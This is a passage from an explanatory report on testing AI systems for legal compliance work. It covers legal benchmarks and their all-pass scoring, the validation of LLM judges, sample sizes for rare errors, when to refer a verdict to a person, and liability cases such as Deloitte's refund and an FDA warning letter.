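An expert then lists the points to grade an answer on, and a second expert checks the list. An answer should be correct if and only if it contains every point. This takes time, and Drozdov, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *Legal Research Bench* that lawyers took about four hours to build each of the benchmark's 413 questions.

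For the Lyon agency's missing laptop, after the encryption key has leaked, the list might look like this:

| Required point | Weight |
|---|---|
| The agency must notify the CNIL | 3 |
| The agency must tell the 300 customers | 3 |
| The encryption exception fails because a stranger may have the key | 2 |
| Both notices must go out without undue delay | 2 |
| The agency must document the breach | 2 |
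| The answer cites the right paragraphs of Articles 33 and 34 | 1 |

An answer that omits only the duty to tell the customers earns 10 of the 13 points, or 77%, although 300 people would never learn that someone may have their passport numbers. An answer that omits only the citations earns 92%. The list doesn't specify when the 72 hours began, because Article 33 leaves that open and competent lawyers should agree on each pass/fail point.

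The company should run each case several times, because a system that gets a case entirely right in 90% of runs gets it right five times in a row only 59% of the time. The company should also hold some cases back from anyone who adjusts the prompts or software, since a system can improve on the cases its developers see without improving on others. In Hugging Face's *Don't Train the Model, Evolve the Harness* (2026), an automated process tuned the software around a model on 24 legal tasks. The model then met 83% of the grading criteria on those tasks and 80% on 100 tasks the process had not seen, so most of the improvement carried over to new tasks.

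### Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark

Harvey, a company that sells AI software to law firms, released its Legal Agent Benchmark in May 2026. *Open-Sourcing Harvey’s Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) explains that the company broke real client matters into tasks that a partner might give a junior lawyer. An agent receives a short instruction and a closed set of files, and must produce a finished document.

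In one task, the agent must find the contracts that a fictional $458 million takeover would affect, assess the risks and write a memo for the board. Experts planted nine legal issues in the files and wrote 57 pass/fail criteria, such as whether the agent points out in the memo that one licence would stop being exclusive. Under all-pass scoring, the agent passes the task only if it meets all 57 criteria. The all-pass rate is the share of tasks the agent passes under this rule.

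Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026) ranks 44 models on 120 private tasks from the benchmark, with internet access turned off. These were some of the results on 19 November 2026:

| Model | Criteria met | Tasks fully passed | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 96.3% | 27.1% | $10.55 |
| Muse Ember | 95.5% | 25.0% | $0.12 |
| Wonder | 96.0% | 23.8% | $7.08 |
| Qwen 4 Max | 95.7% | 21.3% | $12.87 |
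| GPT-6.2 Astra | 94.6% | 16.3% | $7.33 |

The gap between the top two models is only two and a half tasks, so the ranking says little about which is better. The gap between the two percentage columns matters more, and it follows largely from the number of criteria. Harvey hasn't published that number for the private tasks. Its public set, which Mercor's *Harvey LAB* puts at 1,749 tasks and more than 100,000 criteria, has averaged about 57 to 63 criteria per task, depending on the version and sample. If a task had 62 criteria and errors were independent, the leader would fully pass:

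0.963^62 ≈ 10% of tasks

The leading model passed 27% of tasks, more than independent errors would predict, so its errors probably cluster, like the unsupported claims in the GDPR answers. Differences in task length also explain some of the gap. If half the tasks had 30 criteria and half had 94, the average would still be 62, but independent errors would give a pass rate of about 18%. On these figures, the model missed an average of about three criteria in each task it failed. To pass 90% of 62-criterion tasks with independent errors, a model would have to meet 99.8% of the criteria.

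In the first results, published in May in *Initial Results on Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026), the best model fully passed 7.1% of tasks. Scores have risen quickly since then, though some of the rise may come from repairs to the test.

The software around a model can affect results as much as the model does. Hugging Face ran DeepSeek-V4-Pro with five different sets of agent software, and the share of criteria it met ranged from 3.5% to 80.1%. This was partly because the grader read only files saved under the exact name requested, so a sound analysis under the wrong name scored zero. A model's published score may be far from what a company would get with its own software, so the company has to test the complete system its staff will use.

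Other leaderboards use different software and graders, and different models lead them. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026) reported in July that 13 of 28 models did not fully pass any task. The best score on Artificial Analysis' newer *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1* is 20.8%, but that board also gives zero to any task with a material hallucination.

### Legal Research Bench

Harvey's agents get their files from the person who sets the task. In Legal Research Bench, published in October 2026, the agent has to find the law itself by searching the web and a database of US court decisions. Practising lawyers wrote the questions, each with an average of nine required points. An answer counts as correct only if it contains every point and all its cited sources check out. Drozdov and colleagues tested 13 models, including these:

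| Model | All-pass rate | Weighted credit | All-pass rate without tools | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 42.9% | 85.4% | 8.7% | 12 |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.0% | 83.4% | 6.8% | 59 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 38.5% | 85.6% | 7.3% | 25 |
| GLM-5.2 | 31.2% | 82.7% | 3.4% | 23 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 15.5% | 75.3% | 2.9% | 100 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 12.6% | 68.0% | 2.2% | 47 |

Newer models do better. By 5 November, Gemini 4 Carbon led the live leaderboard, Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench* (2026), with 55.8%. The leaderboard's percentages are consistent with scores on the 208-question test set, on which Claude Opus 4.8 scored 43.8%, so the best result has risen by about 12 points.

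The models had the clearest difficulty with conflicting authorities. The 13 models fully passed 20.4% of the time on questions that required reconciling several sources, compared with 29.9% on other questions, and every model did worse when it had to reconcile sources. These questions had slightly fewer required points than the rest, so longer lists of points don't explain the difference. Compliance officers face the same problem when the GDPR and NIS 2 both cover an incident. On questions about how several legal regimes interact, the models fully passed 21.4% of the time.

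Without tools, the all-pass rate fell by an average of 22.5 percentage points. Even the best model's rate without tools was below the worst model's rate with them. The models also had to answer in one go in this test, so not all of the loss came from missing sources. Claude Opus 4.8 still earned 63% of the weighted credit without tools, so its answers would often have looked mostly right.

Taking more steps didn't predict better results. Claude Opus 4.8 took the fewest steps of any model and scored highest, while Kimi K2.6 took about 100 and scored 15.5%. These are different models, so a given model might still do better with more steps. The kind of step may matter more than the number. Grupen and colleagues found that agents that checked a draft and then revised it on Harvey's tasks had all-pass rates 1.5 percentage points higher on average. That is a sizeable difference when the best model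 passes 7%, but the reason may be that better agents revise more often.

### The case for and against all-pass scoring

Grupen and colleagues argue that finding eight of ten risks in a deal doesn't make a report 80% useful, because one of the two missed risks could change the price or stop the sale. Vals AI adds that a partly correct answer can be more dangerous than a wrong one because it seems sound. Both arguments apply to compliance work, where missing a single exception can reverse the conclusion.

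The failures in Legal Research Bench only partly support them. Models missed a point of the highest weight in 29.5% of answers, or about 41% of all failures. The other failed answers had the central conclusion right, but Drozdov and colleagues say the points they missed were often substantive too, such as a specific statute or controlling case. An officer who reads every answer before acting might still find such answers useful, but a company that acts on answers without reading them could not rely on them.

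All-pass scoring also fails a task for missing any criterion, however minor. Harvey's criteria include formatting choices, so a wrong heading can count as much as a wrong deadline. Longer lists of criteria also lower the score. In Legal Research Bench, the all-pass rate was 41.8% on questions with six or fewer required points and 15.2% on those with thirteen or more. Some of that difference may come from harder questions having longer lists, but it still means that the 27% on Harvey's tasks and the 56% on Legal Research Bench can't be fairly compared.

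Faulty criteria do far more damage under all-or-nothing grading than under partial credit. Harvey removed 17 unsolvable criteria from its private set and replaced one mismatched source document. If the set has about 62 criteria per task, those 17 were only 0.2% of the total. But if each was in a different task, 17 of the 120 tasks were impossible to pass, and a perfect lawyer would have scored 86%. Such faults, like the gaps in the official answer key on unemployment law, are found only when someone reads the failed answers.

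All-pass scoring can also be too generous. Alexander (2026), in *When Legal AI Is Evaluated Like Legal Work, the Results Change*, points out that an answer can mention the right legal test but apply it wrongly, and that a score based only on pass/fail checks can hide this. Alexander works for Thomson Reuters, which competes with Harvey, but the objection is sound for any criterion that an answer can meet just by mentioning something. An answer can also contain every required point plus a false one, so the list needs a separate check for harmful additions. LawSites, a legal technology news site, adds that Harvey's idea of good legal work shaped the benchmark.

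Scoring against a list of criteria may not reliably separate better work from worse. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 produce work at three intended quality levels for 30 legal tasks. Practising lawyers then scored the work against criteria or chose the better of two pieces. Rankings from the choices had an average correlation of 0.91 with the intended order, compared with 0.15 for the criteria scores. The gap was smaller for individual judgements, where lawyers favoured the piece intended to be better 67% of the time in direct comparisons and 54% of the time with criteria. The intended order came from the instructions given to the model, not from an independent measure of quality.

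Comparing two pieces of work can help a company choose between systems that have both passed an acceptance test. It can't establish that either piece is safe to use, so the test still needs a list of required points. The company should report the test's all-pass rate together with the share of answers that missed a critical point.

### Validating an LLM judge

Grading one model on 120 tasks with 62 criteria each takes more than 7,000 decisions, so benchmark developers usually use an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's output. Small judging errors add up under all-pass scoring, where an answer must meet every criterion to pass. A judge that wrongly fails 1% of correctly met criteria would pass only 54% of flawless answers on a task with 62 criteria.

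To validate a judge, people grade a sample of the same answers and compare the results. Drozdov and colleagues had three lawyers and three candidate judges grade 341 points from 45 answers. They took the lawyers' majority verdict as the correct one and chose GPT-5.4:

| | Lawyers: pass | Lawyers: fail |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge: pass** | 207 | 19 |
| **Judge: fail** | 24 | 91 |

The judge agreed with the lawyers on 298 points, or 87.4%. Cohen's kappa, the unweighted version of the measure used for the EU AI Act excerpts, allows for the 55.8% agreement expected by chance:

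kappa = (0.874 − 0.558) / (1 − 0.558) ≈ 0.715

The lawyers agreed with each other 83.4% of the time (kappa 0.644). This doesn't support Drozdov and colleagues' conclusion that the judge did at least as well as a lawyer, because they compared the judge with the majority of three lawyers but each lawyer with only one colleague. If pairs of lawyers agreed 83.4% of the time, each lawyer must have agreed with the majority about 92% of the time on average. That 92% overstates the lawyers' reliability, since each had a vote in the majority. The judge is probably about as reliable as a lawyer, but the figures don't show that it is better.

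The overall agreement rate also doesn't show how often the judge passed points that the lawyers failed, which is the more dangerous error. The judge did this on 19 of the 110 points that the lawyers failed, or 17%. Gemini 3.1 Pro did it on only about 9%, but it failed more of the points that the lawyers passed. Drozdov and colleagues preferred GPT-5.4 as the judge because its two kinds of error nearly balanced, which keeps the average score close to the lawyers'. A company that uses a judge to approve individual answers might reasonably prefer the stricter model.

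Other studies show how much judges vary:

- In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a judge that had the official answers passed only about 3% of the answers that people marked wrong, but failed 15% of those they marked correct.
- In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), GPT-4o graded answers to a Polish legal exam and largely overlooked the legal and logical weaknesses that the examining committee had found.
- In *BenGER* (2026), GPT-5.4-mini passed a statistical test for replacing a human reviewer on answers written by people, but failed it on answers written by models, when the researchers used one expert's grades as the reference.

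A company therefore has to validate its judge on answers from the system it is testing. Agreement between two models is weaker evidence than agreement with a lawyer, because the models could share the same mistakes. *Designing Efficient Verifiers for Legal Agents* (Trivedy, Broekhuizen and colleagues, 2026) compared several judges on 2,348 of Harvey's criteria, using Claude Opus 4.7 as the reference. GPT-5.5 gave the same verdict as Opus on 95.7% of them. Claude Haiku 4.5, which a company might pick to save money, passed 48.4% of the criteria that Opus had failed.

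Once a company knows a judge's error rates, it can correct the average score, as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends. Suppose a judge correctly passes 90% of good points and correctly fails 83% of bad ones, which is close to GPT-5.4's record. If it passes 80% of a system's points, the estimated true rate is:

(0.80 + 0.83 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.83 − 1) ≈ 86%

The correction needs its own margin of error because the judge's rates come from a sample. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) also warns against using one correction for several systems without checking that the judge treats them alike.

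No correction makes such a judge good at finding rare errors. If 10 of 1,000 points are wrong, the judge would mark about 8 of them as wrong, along with roughly 100 that are right. A person would have to recheck all the points marked wrong to find the real errors, and read a random sample of the rest to estimate how many errors the judge missed.

### How many cases a rare error needs

A company that has tested 300 cases and found no error may be tempted to call the system error-free. But a system that gets 1% of cases wrong has about a 5% chance of passing such a test:

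0.99^300 ≈ 0.049

At the usual 95% confidence level, the test therefore can't rule out an error rate just under 1%, or about 100 misreadings in 10,000 checks. A handy approximation, called the rule of three, is to divide 3 by the number of cases tested without an error:

| Cases tested, no errors | Highest plausible error rate | Errors in 10,000 checks |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 950 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 295 |
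| 300 | 1.0% | 99 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |

One error in 300 cases raises the limit to about 1.6%. These figures hold only if the cases are a random sample of the work the system will do and the grading is right. If staff picked the cases they remembered best, the limit could be much too low.

The number is also only an average across cases. Suppose 6 of the 300 cases involved an exception to an exception. Even if the model got all six right, its error rate on such cases could still be as high as 39%. A company that worries about these cases should test many more of them and report their results separately.

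Repeating a case adds less information than testing a new one. In Legal Research Bench, the 13 models tended to succeed and fail on the same questions, so 13 answers to one question carried about as much information as two answers to different questions. If a company ran 60 cases five times each and the runs were as similar as those models' answers, its 300 results would carry as much information as roughly 115 independent ones. Runs of the same model may be even more alike, as Claude Opus 4.6's repeated wrong answers on the spacecraft scenarios suggest.

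### When to refer a verdict to a person

The acceptable error rate depends on the consequences of each type of error. If a system wrongly labels a case "compliant", the company may miss a legal duty and not find out until the regulator does. If it wrongly labels a case "non-compliant", someone may spend a few hours on an unnecessary notice. Trivedy and colleagues likewise treat wrongly passing a criterion as worse than wrongly failing one.

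As with the pricing of wrong tax returns, the company can put a cost on each outcome. Let M be the cost of a false "compliant", A the cost of a false "non-compliant", R the cost of having a person review the case, and p the chance that the case is really non-compliant. If the reviewer always gets it right, the company should act on a verdict without review only when the expected cost of an error is below R:

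accept "compliant" if p × M < R, so p < R / M

accept "non-compliant" if (1 − p) × A < R, so p > 1 − R / A

With a review cost of €100 and invented costs for the errors, the limits would be:

| Question | False "compliant" | False "non-compliant" | Accept "compliant" if p is below | Accept "non-compliant" if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the company meet its duty to report a breach? | €50,000 | €500 | 0.2% | 80% |
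| Does a product on sale meet its safety standard? | €20,000 | €20,000 | 0.5% | 99.5% |
| Does an internal form follow the house rules? | €400 | €200 | 25% | 50% |

A person reviews any verdict that falls between the two limits. For breach reports, the system can act on a "non-compliant" verdict even if such verdicts are wrong one time in five, but a "compliant" verdict must be almost certainly right before anyone relies on it. For the safety standard, both errors are serious, since a false alarm could take a sound product off the shelves, so most verdicts need review.

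The company has to estimate p from verdicts that people have checked, because a model's stated confidence may not match how often it is right. The checked cases should also have the same mix of violations and compliant cases that the company meets in practice. Suppose a system misses 10% of violations and correctly clears 95% of compliant cases. If half the test cases are violations, 9.5% of its "compliant" verdicts will be wrong. If only 5% of real cases are violations, the figure falls to about 0.6%. That would be low enough for the internal form but too high for the other two questions.

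To show that fewer than 0.2% of "compliant" verdicts on breach reports are wrong, the company would need to check about 1,500 of them without finding an error. After 300 without an error, the error rate could still be 1%, which puts the expected cost of an unreviewed verdict at up to €500. A review costs €100, so the company should keep sending every "compliant" verdict on a breach to a person. Each verdict the person confirms counts toward the 1,500.

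## Human review and responsibility in compliance departments

A reviewer can miss an error that the company relied on them to find. The regulator will then normally hold the company responsible, whatever software it used. For example, if the Lyon travel agency fails to report a data breach because a model wrongly advised it not to, the CNIL can fine the agency.

In *Deutsche Wohnen* (2023), the EU Court of Justice held that an authority can fine a company under the GDPR only for an intentional or negligent infringement. But a company that should have realised it was breaking the law can't escape a fine by saying it didn't know. Relying on a model's wrong answer is therefore a weak defence, especially when the relevant GDPR article is public and short.

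### The Purolea letter

No published enforcement case appears to have been based on a model misreading a regulation supplied to it. The closest is *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), a warning letter that the US Food and Drug Administration sent in April to a Michigan maker of homeopathic drugs. The firm had used AI agents to write its drug specifications, procedures and production records. Inspectors found that it had distributed its products without process validation, which is evidence that a manufacturing process reliably gives the right result. The firm replied that it hadn't known about this requirement because its AI agent's output had never included it.

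The FDA didn't accept this omission as an excuse. It cited the firm's failure to review the AI-written documents as a separate violation. If production resumes, an authorised person in the firm's quality unit must review and clear anything an AI agent produces for this work.

An FDA warning letter involving herpes products was the fourth to mention AI, according to NutraIngredients' *FDA warning letter surrounding herpes products underscores potential misuse of AI* (2026). The letter doesn't establish whether the AI agent had the regulation in its context or what anyone had asked it. Inspectors also found insects, filth and inadequately tested ingredients, so the firm would have been in trouble even if it hadn't used AI.

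Individuals can be liable too. Under *United States v. Park* (1975), American courts can convict managers for violations of food and drug law that they had the authority to prevent, even without proof that the managers knew about the violations. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority can fine senior managers who didn't take reasonable steps to prevent a breach in their area. By contrast, a data protection officer isn't personally responsible for the company's failure to comply with the GDPR, according to the EU authorities' guidelines.

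### What regulators expect

In its *2026 annual regulatory oversight report* (2025), the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokerage firms, lists "incorrect interpretation of rules" among the risks of AI hallucination. FINRA's rules apply in the same way whatever technology a firm uses. FINRA suggests that firms test their systems, store prompts and outputs, record which model version they used and when, and have people check the results. These are suggestions, but FINRA's Rule 3110 already requires firms to have a reasonable system of supervision.

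Recording the model version may not be enough. In Simpson and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 4.6 gave different answers in March and April under the same name, so a firm also needs to rerun some of its test cases regularly.

FINRA published its next report on 7 December 2026. Almazora (2026), in *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny*, writes that a quarter of member firms have reported using generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier. FINRA suggests that firms using AI agents keep detailed logs of the agents' activity, establish clear authority to shut them down, and give them no access to systems for trading, payments or changing accounts. In August, Shaw (2026), in *5 AI-related steps to take before the SEC examiner knocks*, reported that few firms had adopted clear policies on human oversight.

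In September 2025 the FCA announced that it planned no extra rules for AI and would rely on existing ones. European data protection authorities have published much more about the personal data in AI systems than about companies asking those systems what the GDPR requires.

The FDA could go further than FINRA because its regulations already require a quality unit to approve procedures and specifications. Using an unreviewed document therefore breaks a rule even if the document is correct. The GDPR has no similar review requirement for decisions about data breaches, so an agency that reports a breach on time breaks no review rule even if nobody checked the model's reasoning.

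### How contracts and insurance divide the loss

A company that has paid a fine may try to recover the money from its software vendor, but standard terms make this difficult. Under clause 4.3 of its services agreement with OpenAI, a business customer is "solely responsible" for using the output and evaluating its accuracy. OpenAI's *Business terms* contain nearly the same wording. A large customer may be able to negotiate better terms. A buyer relying on a vendor's advertised accuracy should ask the vendor to put that figure in the contract.

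An adviser usually owes its client more care than a software vendor does, but it also limits what it promises. Deloitte's *Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), written for the Australian government, states that the work isn't legal advice and that the firm accepts no duty of care to anyone else. The firm's letters also carry a notice that an approved scheme limits its liability. Such schemes cap the damages that professionals in Australia can owe.

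Professional indemnity insurance covers claims over negligent advice, so it may pay when an adviser misreads a rule for a client. It usually doesn't cover a company that misreads a rule for itself. Fines are harder to insure against, and the UK's Financial Conduct Authority forbids firms from insuring against its penalties. Since January 2026, American insurers have also had standard wording they can add to general liability policies to exclude claims arising from generative AI. A company should therefore ask its insurer in writing how each policy treats AI.

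If a consultant passes an unchecked model answer to the Lyon agency and the CNIL fines the agency, the loss might fall like this:

| Party | What it may have to pay | What limits this |
|---|---|---|
| The agency | The fine, and any claims from customers | Its contracts with others don't bind the CNIL |
| The consultant | A refund, or damages for negligent advice | Disclaimers and caps on liability |
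| The consultant's insurer | The agency's claim against the consultant | Exclusions and the policy's maximum |
| The model's vendor | Usually little | The customer's duty to check the output |

### Deloitte's refund in Australia

In December 2024, Australia's employment department hired Deloitte for about A$440,000 to review the computer system behind automated welfare penalties, including checking its code against legislation and policy. The Associated Press (2025) reported that Deloitte's 237-page report, published the following July, cited nonexistent academic works and contained an invented quotation from a federal court judgment. Chris Rudge, the academic who alerted the media, found up to 20 errors in the report.

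The Australian Department of Finance's *FOI 25-26/084* includes Deloitte's explanation of the errors in its review. After finishing the review, staff used ChatGPT and an in-house AI tool to shorten a summary of a court case and to complete and format the citations, which the firm calls publishing tasks. Staff supplied the full list of sources for the citations, but errors still got in. Deloitte wrote that its staff had been trained to check AI output against sources, and that their checks corrected some errors but missed others. A company that reserves careful checking for legal analysis could easily make the same mistake, because shortening a summary and formatting citations don't look like legal analysis.

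The employment department had agreed to the use of AI to analyse computer code, but Deloitte hadn't told it about these other uses. In September 2025 the department demanded back the final instalment of A$97,587.11, about 22% of the price. It gave two reasons in its letter, which is in the Australian Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Documents released under FOI*. The final payment depended on a report that met professional quality standards, and Deloitte had admitted breaking its own policy on telling clients about AI. Because the department relied on the quality of the report, it did not have to show that the errors had caused a loss. It later confirmed to CFO Dive that Deloitte had repaid the money.

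Deloitte stood by its findings, and the department agreed that the substance of the report hadn't changed. Rudge considered the false quotation more serious than the false references, because the government was relying on the report to check its own legal compliance. Most of the documented errors are fabrications, so the case provides little evidence of how often advisers' models misread rules.

The Australian government already had suitable model clauses for its contracts. The Australian Government Solicitor's *Legal update no327* says they require a supplier to get approval to use AI, check the output for accuracy and keep detailed records. But these clauses were optional, according to Oberon Review's *New AI plan for the APS sets out expectations for contractors*. The Australian Department of Finance's *FOI 25-26/174* shows that similar terms are now in the standard work orders for consultants,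 where they apply if the agency consents to the use of AI.

The Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador now requires suppliers to disclose any intended use of AI before they can win a contract, according to The Independent's *Province updated public procurement process days after Deloitte AI scandal exposed*. The province made the change after a separate Deloitte report, on healthcare, also appeared to contain AI errors.

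### How well reviewers catch errors

No one seems to have planted errors in a model's compliance answers and counted how many compliance officers found. The closest figure comes from Wang and colleagues' test on Chinese standards, in which human reviewers found 83% of the planted errors. Finding errors was their only task, so a tired compliance officer reading a fluent answer may do worse.

Even catching 83% of errors may not be enough. If a model misread 5% of cases and reviewers caught 83% of those, 0.85% of the final answers would still be wrong. That is more than four times the 0.2% limit calculated earlier for breach reports, which assumed that reviewers make no mistakes.

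People and models can miss different things. In *LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications* (2026), a model made 396 rule checks on 11 loan applications. It missed two known exceptions to the bank's lending policy, but it also found some that the manual review had overlooked, such as missing collateral. In one miss, the model identified the exception but marked the rule as compliant because the application already mentioned it. The sample is too small to estimate how often the model catches exceptions. Still, a reviewer who only confirms or rejects the model's findings would lose the benefit of a second, independent reading.

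Pressure from management can make people less careful about the law. *HireWatch* (2026) gave people with hiring experience the same recruitment task as several models. Those given no instruction about the law averaged 1.2% on the study's measure of violations, while those given a company policy memo that pressured them averaged 11.6%. A strong instruction to comply with the law brought the average down to 1.9%. The groups had only 36 to 41 people, and they were recruiting rather than reviewing. But a compliance officer whose manager wants to launch a product faces similar pressure, so it makes sense to print the legal duty on the review form and have the officer report to someone other than that manager.

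Showing reviewers the source beside the answer should help them check it. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (Farzi, Dietz and Lewis, 2026) describes a prototype for lawyers who check summaries of witness testimony. It displays the summary and a list of possible problems beside the transcript, with the supporting lines highlighted. In one example, the summary mentions a life insurance policy worth $10 million, but the witness confirmed only the amount, so the software marks the citation as insufficient. It also lists facts that the summary left out, which helps with the omissions that reviewers find hardest to see.

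Farzi and colleagues haven't tested whether lawyers catch more errors with the system. They cite a 2021 study in which highlighting the source text reduced legal experts' editing time and increased their trust in the software. Greater trust is useful only if the highlighted passage supports the claim, and the system highlights passages that don't support it in the same way. A model also compiles the list of missing facts, so the lawyer won't see any that it overlooks.

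Software can look for errors before a person does, but it also raises false alarms. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, planted citation errors in 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs. GPT-5, working as an agent, caught 84.4% of them, but its F1 score of 55% implies that about 59% of its warnings were false alarms.

Software can easily find some errors that a careful reader would miss. Bücheler, Watson and Richards (2026), in *From Regulation to Implementation*, had five models produce 400 battery passports, the digital product records that EU law is introducing for batteries. The passports nearly always included the required information, so a lawyer reading for content might well have approved them. But only 63.2% matched the required data format, and only 13 of the 400 passed the full technical validator. A company should run such a validator before anyone reads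 the output.

The same models also wrote 400 data protection impact assessments. The GDPR requires these before high-risk processing but sets no standard format for them. The assessments often left out topics such as how long the company would keep the data and what risk would remain. Most models did better when the prompt listed 21 required items instead of quoting Article 35, partly because the list included much of what the researchers were scoring. A reviewer can use a similar list to look for gaps.

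None of these studies measured how much time a model saves once someone has checked its work. A company can calculate this for itself:

time saved = time by hand − preparation − checking − (share redone × time by hand)

Suppose a compliance officer takes an hour to answer a question by hand. With a model, the officer spends 5 minutes preparing the input and 35 minutes checking the answer, and has to redo one answer in ten from scratch. The model then saves an average of 14 minutes per question. If checking takes 50 minutes, working by hand is a minute faster on average.

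### A division of labour

Simmons & Simmons' *Case study* (2026) describes how the law firm builds registers of legal obligations for banks and other financial institutions. Software collects the regulations and converts them into a common format. A model then splits the text into provisions, summarises and tags each obligation, and gathers the client's relevant policies and controls. Lawyers decide whether those controls are sufficient and check all the model's output at every stage.

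This leaves the open-ended judgement to lawyers and the sorting to the model. However, the case study is partly an advertisement, and Simmons & Simmons doesn't give error rates or explain what it logs or when it escalates a case. *LLM-Assisted Review Prioritization for German Statutory Health Insurance Websites* (2026) fills some of these gaps by describing a process in which a model picks out pages for closer review. Before anyone makes a public claim about an insurer's page, a person checks the quotation, its context, the legal or medical source and the best counterargument. A specialist joins the review where necessary, and the reviewers record the decision.

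A person also needs to confirm the clause numbers a model cites. In *Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Automated Regulatory Gap Analysis*, Mariyanayagam (2026) had GPT-5.1 match 93 security risks to the clauses that cover them. With a search step, the model named the right clause 79.6% of the time for an ISO standard, but only 33.3% of the time for the EU's technical guidance on NIS 2.

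For a data breach at the Lyon agency, the work could look like this:

| Stage | Software | Person | Log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule text | Collects Articles 4, 33 and 34 and the provisions they depend on | A lawyer confirms that the set is current and complete | The exact text and its date |
| Duties | Lists each duty, exception and deadline with its paragraph | The lawyer approves the list, and checks it again when the law changes | The approved list and the lawyer's name |
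| Facts | Takes times and types of data from the incident records, and marks gaps | The compliance officer questions staff and fills the gaps | The records used and any open questions |
| Verdict | Proposes an answer with its sources and the best counterargument | The officer checks the claims and decides | The prompt, output, model version, decision and reasons |
| Notice | Drafts the notice and checks for missing fields | An authorised manager approves and sends it | The final notice and the time sent |

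Much of the saving comes from the second row, because the lawyer's approved list serves every breach until the law changes. The officer should escalate a case to the lawyer in any of these situations:

- The officer wants to send no notice.
- The officer and the model disagree.
- A document that could change the answer is missing.
- Another law, such as NIS 2, may also apply.
- The verdict depends on an open term, such as whether a risk is "unlikely", and the facts are close.

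Escalation mustn't use up the 72 hours. If the lawyer hasn't answered by hour 48, for example, the officer can send an initial notice and add the details later, as Article 33(4) allows. The log should leave out the passport numbers so that a leak of the log wouldn't be another breach.

The company can use the same process to test its own reviewers by adding a few deliberately altered verdicts to the queue, counting how many the officers catch, and withdrawing the rest before anyone acts on them. Twenty cases give only a rough estimate. If the officers catch 17, their true catch rate could be anywhere from about 62% to 97%.
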